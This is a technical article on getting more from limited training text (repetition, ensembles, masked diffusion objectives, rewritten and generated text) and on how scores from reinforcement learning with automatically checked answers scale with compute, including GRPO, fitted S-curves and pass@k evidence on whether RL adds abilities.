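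The drawback is that the ranking compares extrapolations, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. The estimate of 3.43 is based on four model sizes, and repeating the runs with different random seeds moved it by at most 0.02. The estimate of 3.17 is less certain. For each model size, the researchers trained ensembles of up to five members and extrapolated to infinitely many. They then fitted another curve through those four extrapolated values, so errors in them carry over into the final estimate. The trained models support a smaller claim, that the best single model was worth 2.09 times as much text and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was worth 3.75 times as much.

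The experiments also stopped at 1.6 billion tokens. Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, trained on 15.5 trillion, almost 10,000 times as many (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Kim and colleagues do find similar slopes and floors for all three recipes as the amount of text grows, which suggests that the fivefold advantage would persist. Even then, the advantage would be a one-time gain. A factor of 5.17 equals about 56 years of growth in web text at 3% a year, but if demand for text doubled every year, it would use up that gain in less than two and a half years.

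In a test closer to current practice, they continued pretraining an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three math benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained with the usual settings on the full 73 billion tokens. Repetition and ensembling helped, but heavier weight decay did not, so at least one part of the recipe doesn't automatically carry over to continued pretraining.

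### The same text with a different objective

Masked diffusion language models make it possible to test whether the objective itself causes the overfitting. Researchers can keep the text, model size and most of the network the same and change what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss on a passage is

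−Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

For a diffusion model, the training program picks a random rate *r* between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability *r*, and has the model fill in the blanks using the text on both sides. The loss is the average over many random maskings of

−(1/*r*) Σ log *p*(hidden token | all visible tokens)

Dividing by *r* makes up for the small number of blanks when *r* is low. The blanks change every time, so the model almost never gets the same exercise twice.

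Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models. On 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and overfit with longer training. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. Diffusion did much worse with little training. Earlier studies that used only fresh text found that it needed up to 16 times as much compute to match autoregressive training.

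*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover with billion-parameter models, each trained on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. Diffusion overtook autoregressive training when there were 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens of unique text, but with more unique text it had not caught up by the end of the run. The crossover came earlier for larger models and later for higher-quality text. In a larger test, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model scored higher on coding benchmarks.

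Neither result gives much reason to pretrain frontier models by diffusion. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' fit, the compute needed to reach the crossover grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.174, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. If their formula holds for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, diffusion would do better only with fewer than about 80 billion unique tokens. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used 25 to 100 million tokens, but laboratories have trillions. The result matters more for fields such as robotics and healthcare, where data is scarce.

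There is also a dispute about whether diffusion deserves the credit. Both comparisons gave the autoregressive models settings that overfit easily, including, as Xu and colleagues point out, the usual weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 million tokens with much stronger weight decay. For models with 257 million parameters, the losses were:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
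|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The autoregressive lead in the bottom row is weak evidence of a real advantage, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the model's true average surprise. The researchers also tuned the strong setting on autoregressive models and reused it for diffusion. The fairest reading is a tie, and they found about the same at two other model sizes.

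Comparing models by test accuracy avoids comparing two kinds of loss. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained 600-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The autoregressive model averaged 46.8% over six benchmarks, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1%. An autoregressive model trained on randomly masked input averaged 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of diffusion's advantage. An autoregressive model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, had the highest average, at 51.3%.

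Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to autoregressive training helped but did not close the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from masking or from dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The disagreement may come partly from where the dropout is applied, since Gao and colleagues also gained little from attention dropout and got their 51.3% from dropout in the other main type of layer. Prabhudesai and colleagues did nearly match diffusion by training an autoregressive model to predict the tokens in 16 different orders.

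Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined several such variations in a 150-million-parameter model. They replaced some input tokens at random, reversed some passages and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. This lowered the best loss on 75 million tokens from 4.015 to 3.805. But their weight decay was only a third of the usual strength, so heavier decay might have achieved some of the same improvement. When Xu and colleagues added masked copies of the text to training that already used strong weight decay, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell only from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, which is useful but much less than the first comparisons suggested.

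### Rewritten and generated text

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as questions and answers or as tables. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) cites one study in which rewritten web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given level of performance, not how good it can eventually get from a fixed collection of text.

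Qin and colleagues measured that limit more directly in models with 14 to 600 million parameters, using up to 16 rewritten versions of each document. They treated rewritten text as equivalent to a smaller amount of fresh text and found that this amount levels off as they add more versions. With 20 original tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that for a 600-million-parameter model, unlimited rewriting is worth at most about 0.7 times the original collection in fresh text, while plain repetition is worth up to about 4 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives limits of about 0.03 times for rewriting and 1.5 times for repetition.

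The figures for 7 billion parameters are extrapolations and probably understate the benefit of rewriting in general. The model that did the rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model may gain little from a weaker model's paraphrases. A stronger rewriter could add knowledge that the original documents lack, but the experiment didn't test this. Researchers also disagree about how to estimate the value of repeated text. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula and concluded that it falls as tokens per parameter increase. Chai and Xiong read it off measured curves and found that it generally rises.

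Generated text can help even when it contains no new information. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, much better than the first model's and as good as the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. It may do better because it combines what the first model learned with what it learns itself, as a small ensemble would. The real text in the mixture matters because other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on the output of earlier models.

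### Has pretraining ended?

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. In 2026, several laboratories reported that pretraining was going well. Amodei told Patel in February that the scaling laws for pretraining had continued and that Anthropic was still getting gains from it. In June, the keynote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) stated that "the scaling laws are holding".

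Those are statements by companies that sell AI, but Microsoft AI has also published a curve for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Bu and colleagues give the formula, in which *C* is the number of training operations:

*L* = 0.696 + 0.428 / (*C* / 10<sup>22</sup>)<sup>0.177</sup>

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. Bu and colleagues fitted their own formula to much smaller models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 recorded checkpoints. They predicted the model's final loss to within 0.3%, so pretraining did not stall at this size.

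Microsoft trained these models for more than one epoch and kept the amount of repetition the same in small and large runs, so the larger runs used more unique text. The curve shows that next-token prediction keeps scaling when developers reuse text to some extent, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute grew while the supply of text stayed fixed.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 report described high-quality human text as increasingly limited, and the company generated synthetic text to get more out of what it had. A year later, *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI reports that the new model's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, and attributes the gain to changes in the network and better training and data recipes. A commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, takes the company's roadmap to mean that pretraining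 has to catch up first.

Sutskever's prediction has held up well if "as we know it" meant training on ever more new human text, using each text once. Microsoft repeats its text, and Moonshot adds generated text. But both still get better models from more compute, and the OpenAI losses described earlier fell faster in 2026 than before, so he was wrong about the next two years if he meant that pretraining would stop producing better models.

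It is unclear how much more a model could learn from each token. Amodei told Patel that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of tokens when people see far fewer words. He also pointed out that a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, so some of its training may do what evolution did for us. The gap between models and people may therefore overstate the room for improvement.

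## Rewards from automatic checking and the curves they produce

A model can also learn from text it writes itself, if there is a way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. A short program can compare the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run unit tests on code the model writes. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Nobody has to write out a solution, so a shortage of human text matters less. But developers need problems that have checkable answers and suit the model's current ability.

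This kind of RL began as a small addition to pretraining. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Other laboratories soon increased their RL compute tenfold from one model to the next, with no established way to forecast how much the increase would improve the models.

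### One update, step by step

Many recent methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each problem in a training batch, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The answers differ because the model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. A checker then gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

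Next, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Since each answer is compared with its own group's average, it doesn't get a higher advantage just because the problem is easy.

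GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so a rare correct answer has a strong effect.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and makes a good opening less likely if the solution turns out wrong. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in correct answers. RL therefore takes a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns, since an answer may run to thousands of tokens but the checker's pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information.

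In large training runs, some GPUs generate answers while others update the model, so the model has usually changed by the time an answer is used for an update. To correct for this, the training program weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The program also limits the influence of extreme ratios, since a few of them could otherwise dominate the update.

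### When all the answers get the same mark

If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group took as much compute as any other and teaches nothing. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *n* answers all get the same mark is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Success rate | Uniform groups, 16 answers | Uniform groups, 512 answers |
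|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | about 0% |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01% or 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% |

At a success rate of 50%, only about one group of 16 in 33,000 is uniform. At 1% or 99%, about 85% are.

Training on a problem that the model already solves 99% of the time wastes only compute, since the model has little left to learn from it. A problem that it solves 0.01% of the time might teach it a great deal, but the model almost never produces a correct answer for the update to reinforce.

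Larger groups help with rare successes, but sampling 512 answers per problem takes 32 times as much compute as sampling 16. Dropping problems the model has mastered saves compute. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem whose pass rate had reached 90%, and excluded from the update any group whose answers all received the same reward. Neither step makes an unsolved problem solvable, so as the model improves, a fixed collection has fewer and fewer useful problems left, meaning those the model solves only some of the time.

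### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, who did most of this work at Meta, wanted to forecast a long RL run from its early part. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 math problems, minus 1,000 that they held out for testing. Every 100 updates, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. Its average pass rate, *R*, followed an S-curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> / *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

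*C* is the compute spent on RL and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the longest run, *B* was 1.70. A model on that curve has made 2% of its gain at a tenth of the midpoint compute and 98% at ten times the midpoint, so almost all of the gain comes within a hundredfold range of compute. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute cuts the remaining distance to the ceiling by a factor of about three. On the pretraining curve that Microsoft AI published for MAI-Base-2, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. The comparison is rough because pass rates and losses are different quantities, but it shows that an RL run of this kind approaches its limit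 much sooner than pretraining does.

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the longest run. The formula, fitted to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. In three shorter runs with identical settings, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

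The forecast depended on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, but 74% when fitted without the first 5,000 hours. The S-curve predicted 64.5% both times. The two formulas are nearly the same at high compute, so the S-curve does better because it more accurately describes the earlier rise in pass rate.

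Khatri and colleagues label their equation "fixed model and training data", so its ceiling applies only under those conditions. In their setup, more compute means going through the same problems again. The 65% pass rate is the result for one 8-billion-parameter model, one collection of problems and one set of training choices. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model trained with the same recipe, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with one-sixth of its RL compute. Increasing the maximum answer length from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

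### A plateau can come from rounding

Some technical choices changed the fitted ceiling substantially. The GPUs that generate answers and the ones that update the model run different software, which rounds numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This error carries into the ratio that weights the token. When the researchers computed the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

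The type of loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update, also affected the ceiling. The starting recipe used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that stops training on a token once its probability has moved past a set limit. CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps training on it, and GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer. Both had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

Other choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. Three ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well. Continuously streaming finished answers to the update left fewer GPUs idle, so the model reached nearly the same ceiling with less compute.

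The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling. Replacing CISPO with DAPO made the curve less steep (*B* was 1.77 instead of 2.01), but the model reached about the same level. Removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt Llama 4 Scout. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore reflects the effect of better precision in a recipe that had other weaknesses, and it won't carry over to every RL run.

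Many of the first comparisons also lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The starting recipe became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers were reaching the length limit. The ceilings for those runs are therefore extrapolated from short and sometimes unstable training.

Even so, an RL run can flatten either because the model has learned what it can from the problems or, as the precision result shows, because of a numerical fault that a developer could fix. The curve can also keep rising without broader progress. With small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

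### Curves without a ceiling

The graphs that AI companies have published show less sign of levelling off. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. It includes a plot in which o1's accuracy on AIME, a math contest for strong high school students, rises steadily with RL compute on a logarithmic axis. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 seven months later, it reported that another tenfold increase in training compute still brought clear gains.

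Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the growth as log-linear:

*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + *b* log(*C* / *C*<sub>ref</sub>)

Amodei reported this trend at Anthropic, and its formula has no upper limit. Meta measured compute in training steps and found the same trend both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

These graphs are weaker evidence against a ceiling than they appear. Meta's log-linear result is for problems the model trained on, and for held-out tasks the company reports smooth improvement without giving a formula. OpenAI gave neither a formula nor a forecast to check. Neither company has said whether the problems stayed the same throughout. A developer who keeps adding harder problems may keep raising the ceiling, and the combined curve could climb for much longer than any one S-curve. So the company graphs don't contradict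 the result of Khatri and colleagues, who held the problems fixed.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also report a log-linear law, but theirs describes the error rate, the share of problems the model gets wrong:

log(1 − *R*) = −*k* log *C* + *E*

This is a power law: each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The formula in effect assumes a ceiling of 100%, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. The curve is hard to distinguish from the log-linear law for scores while the error rate has changed only a little.

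Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The same functional form also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at most about 59% of the held-out problems, so these results barely test assumptions about what happens as errors approach zero.

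The steepness, *k*, depends on the size of the model. In their fit it grows with the number of parameters, *N*, but levels off:

*k*(*N*) = *K*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + *N*<sub>0</sub> / *N*)

At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute, because a smaller model can be updated more times with that compute. A larger model still learned more from each problem.

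With the total amount of training fixed, Tan and colleagues could use each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss of accuracy, but at 100 times the model clearly overfit. In pretraining, repeated text starts to lose value after about four passes. RL probably tolerates more repetition because the model learns from its own answers and writes new ones on every pass.

### Two formulas, two longer runs

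Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley tested the two kinds of curve against each other in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two runs, one on 48,000 math problems and one on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the S-curve and the log-linear law for scores to the first 200 updates of each run, then continued both runs to update 350, nearly doubling the compute.

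Over the first 200 updates, the formulas often fit the scores almost equally well, each explaining between about 85% and 99% of the variation on individual benchmarks. Their predictions then diverged, and the math-only run stayed closer to the log-linear one. The run that included code began to level off. The S-curve predicted that run's later scores better on math, on planning and on average, while the log-linear law increasingly overshot them.

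The coefficients that Cheng, Huang and colleagues published show how little the early data constrain the later curve. For the run with code, they imply these AIME 2024 scores:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-curve | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |
| 400,000 | 47% | 89% |

The two curves differ by at most two points between 1,000 and 4,000 hours. At 400,000 hours, the log-linear law predicts that the model will solve nearly 90% of the problems, while the other curve predicts less than half. The log-linear law would pass 100% at about 1.3 million hours, so it must fail eventually, but it could be useful over a wide range before then.

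Fitted ceilings can also depend on choices that seem harmless, such as the unit of compute. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the same scores from the run with code gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates. For the math-only run, the best fit on that benchmark put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which means the data barely curved.

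These runs are not good evidence that math and code follow different laws. The math benchmarks also leveled off in the run with code, and there was only one run of each kind, so chance may have played a part. The Berkeley group's test was also harder in one respect than those of Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues. They measured progress on held-out problems from the training collection, while the Berkeley group used outside benchmarks, including some in subjects the model hadn't trained on. Forecasts for math held up better than those for coding and planning.

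All this evidence comes from short extrapolations. The Berkeley runs extended to nearly twice the compute used to fit their curves, the longest ScaleRL run to twice, and the Llama 4 Scout run to almost three times. OpenAI increased compute tenfold from o1 to o3. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run for another month, but a forecast for the next generation's budget depends mostly on the shape assumed for the curve.

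### Why both formulas fit

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why such different formulas describe the same data. In their model, solving a problem takes two stages. The system first selects a strategy, such as algebra or an exhaustive search, and then carries it out. RL raises the probability, *u*, of selecting a strategy that works. To derive a curve, they simplify further. There is only one training problem, and the system has already become as good as it will get at carrying out the valid strategies. Under these conditions, their equations make *u* grow at a rate proportional to

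[*u*(1 − *u*)]<sup>2</sup>

The factor *u*(1 − *u*) appears twice because two effects each contribute it once. The training signal is strongest when half the attempts succeed and vanishes when all or none do, as it does for the groups of 16. A given change in the network's raw scores also shifts a probability most when that probability is near one half. Progress is therefore very slow near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as much training as going from 10% to 50%, and going from 90% to 99% takes about seven times as much as going from 50% to 90%.

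The result is an S-shaped curve that matches neither formula exactly. According to the theorems, each formula can approximate it over a limited stretch. If *u* rises from *a* to *b* during the fitted part of the run, the error in the score shrinks at least as fast as (*b* − *a*)<sup>2</sup>, so halving *b* − *a* cuts the error bound to about a quarter. When *u* goes from 65% to 95%, for example, the error is at most 4.9 points for the S-curve formula and 1.75 for the log-linear law. The S-curve formula has the tighter bound over most other stretches the researchers examined.

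This explains the good fits but gives little reason to trust either formula beyond the measured range. Almost any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a log-linear approximation with this kind of error is a weak prediction. In the theory, the S-curve's ceiling is also part of the approximation, so the fitted *A* may differ from the level that training would reach, even when the curve matches every measured point.

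The derivation uses a simpler update than GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation. That division makes updates larger when successes or failures are rare, so progress at the start and end of a real run may be less slow than in the derivation. Real training also involves thousands of problems at different stages, and a model can get better at carrying out strategies while it learns to select them.

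### How to divide a budget of attempts

A curve from a single recipe also hides a choice about how to spend the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget by the number of answers the model writes:

*C* = problems per update × answers per problem × number of updates

A million answers are enough for about 3,900 updates if each update uses 32 problems and 8 answers per problem. With 512 answers per problem, they are enough for only 61. More answers per problem give a more reliable estimate of which ones are better than average, but the model is updated fewer times.

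In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models, the best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then leveled off. Training with small groups of answers improved results quickly but plateaued early, while larger groups were slower but kept improving for longer. A developer who tested only groups of 8 might therefore mistake the limit of that setting for the limit of RL. On a set of easier problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, groups of 512 gave the best results at high compute, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better.

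For problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the group size that gave the best average pass rate leveled off at a smaller number, even though rare successes need more attempts. Very large groups used much of the budget on problems the model still never solved, while smaller ones allowed more updates on the problems it had begun to solve. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues instead counted how many hard problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, larger groups did better. On the easier set, larger groups mainly helped the model get all four attempts right.

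In theory, small groups and many updates work better when training on a single problem. In practice, large groups work better, partly because an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Even on the easier set, some problems ended training with pass rates near zero. Progress was more even across problems with larger groups.

The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of answers per problem. On the easier set, varying the number of problems changed the final pass rate by 1.9%, while varying the number of answers per problem changed it by 9.2%. On the harder set, the two effects were similar, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues found that the split between problems and answers hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers per problem and kept the total number of answers per update fixed, so they would have missed most of the effect.

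Even with better allocation, training still needs new problems. With 6,000 training problems, results on held-out problems kept improving up to 512 answers per problem. With 500, results peaked at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. The choice of problems also affects which abilities the model keeps. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it lost the ability to solve many easier ones. Replacing half of the training set with easier problems largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

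## Whether reinforcement learning adds to what pretraining supplies

RL reinforces answers that the model itself generates, so it isn't obvious that RL can teach a model anything it couldn't already do. It may only make the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce after pretraining. If so, pretraining limits what the model can achieve, and extra RL compute stops helping once the model produces its best available solution every time. If RL also builds new abilities, more RL compute could keep improving the model.

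Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore mostly reflects the problems the model solves reliably, while pass@*k* at large *k* depends on its rare successes.

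### One score can rise while the other falls

On a hypothetical test with only two problems, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2% before RL. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero, perhaps because the method that works on A has displaced the one that B needs.

| Attempts | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
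| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is far better for someone who asks once, but the original pretrained model is slightly better for someone who can make 16 attempts and recognize a correct answer.

The result would look similar if B had fallen to 0.1% instead of zero. Pass@256 would drop to 61%, but with 4,096 attempts the trained model would solve nearly everything again. A language model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so no number of failures proves that it can't produce a solution. Whether a model "could already" solve a problem is therefore a matter of degree, and pass@*k* measures whether it can find a solution in a practical number of attempts.

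### Evidence that RL only selects

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on math, coding and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before RL than after it when given 128 attempts.

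The researchers also tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it was trained on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| RL updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
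| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 updates, pass@1 on held-out problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 updates, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, and most of the loss in pass@256 came in this period. This looks a lot like overfitting to a small set of training problems, so a larger set might have reduced the loss.

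A model can also guess the right answer to a math problem, which would inflate pass@*k*. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the original model's pass@*k* on GSM8K.

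They then measured the probability that the original model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions. It was high, similar to that of the original model's own more typical answers, which suggests that RL had moved the model toward solutions it was already likely to produce. This test used only two problems, so it can't rule out new solutions on other problems.

Unlike RL, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, improved a 7-billion-parameter model at every number of attempts. A network of that size can evidently hold more ability than its pretraining gave it, but RL did not add that ability in these experiments.

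### Longer training and wider sampling

The RL runs behind these results were short. ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project that trained a small model for thousands of updates, reported wider coverage, according to the Berkeley study by Cheng and colleagues.

A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team kept such a run going. Without intervention, the model's answers became more and more alike, which left RL fewer differences between attempts to learn from. The team sampled answers with more randomness and added a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. As the model improved, the penalty came to dominate training, so the team periodically replaced the reference copy with the current model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 136,000 problems in five areas, and its scores improved by 14.7% on math and 54.8%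 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers between the required tags. The report gives no pass@*k* comparison, so it is evidence that RL can continue for a long time but not that RL widened the model's coverage.

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 updates. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued from that point with 512 answers per problem instead of 16, and performance on math rose again. Their explanation for why more answers should help is that probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of the sampled answers lowers that of everything else, including correct answers that the model didn't sample. A solution that the model writes 1% of the time is usually missing from a group of 16 but rarely from a group of 512. Small groups can therefore make rare solutions rarer, even when every reward is right. The derivation covers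 one simplified update and the experiment used one small model, but together they suggest that some of the narrowing comes from how many answers developers sample, not from a limit of RL.

Larger groups still can't help with a problem that the model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the model a little outside help with such problems. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem and chose 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability: 10 that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it failed to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to those 20, then ran ordinary RL. Three rounds raised pass@256 on three math benchmarks by 9.8 points, averaged over five models, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This agrees with what Yue and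 colleagues found about distillation, since the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. But the teacher supplied solutions to only 20 problems a round, which suggests that RL can build a good deal on a small amount of teaching.

### Gains and losses in the same model

The Berkeley study produced both outcomes. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem before and after RL on math. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the results were:

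| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Across the three math benchmarks and two models (the other was Google's Gemma 3), coverage fell in five of six cases, but several of the changes are tiny. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the drop on AIME 2024 came from two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. A change that size would occur by chance about half the time even if RL had no effect. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model with 1,024 attempts can get nearly every question right at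 least once by guessing.

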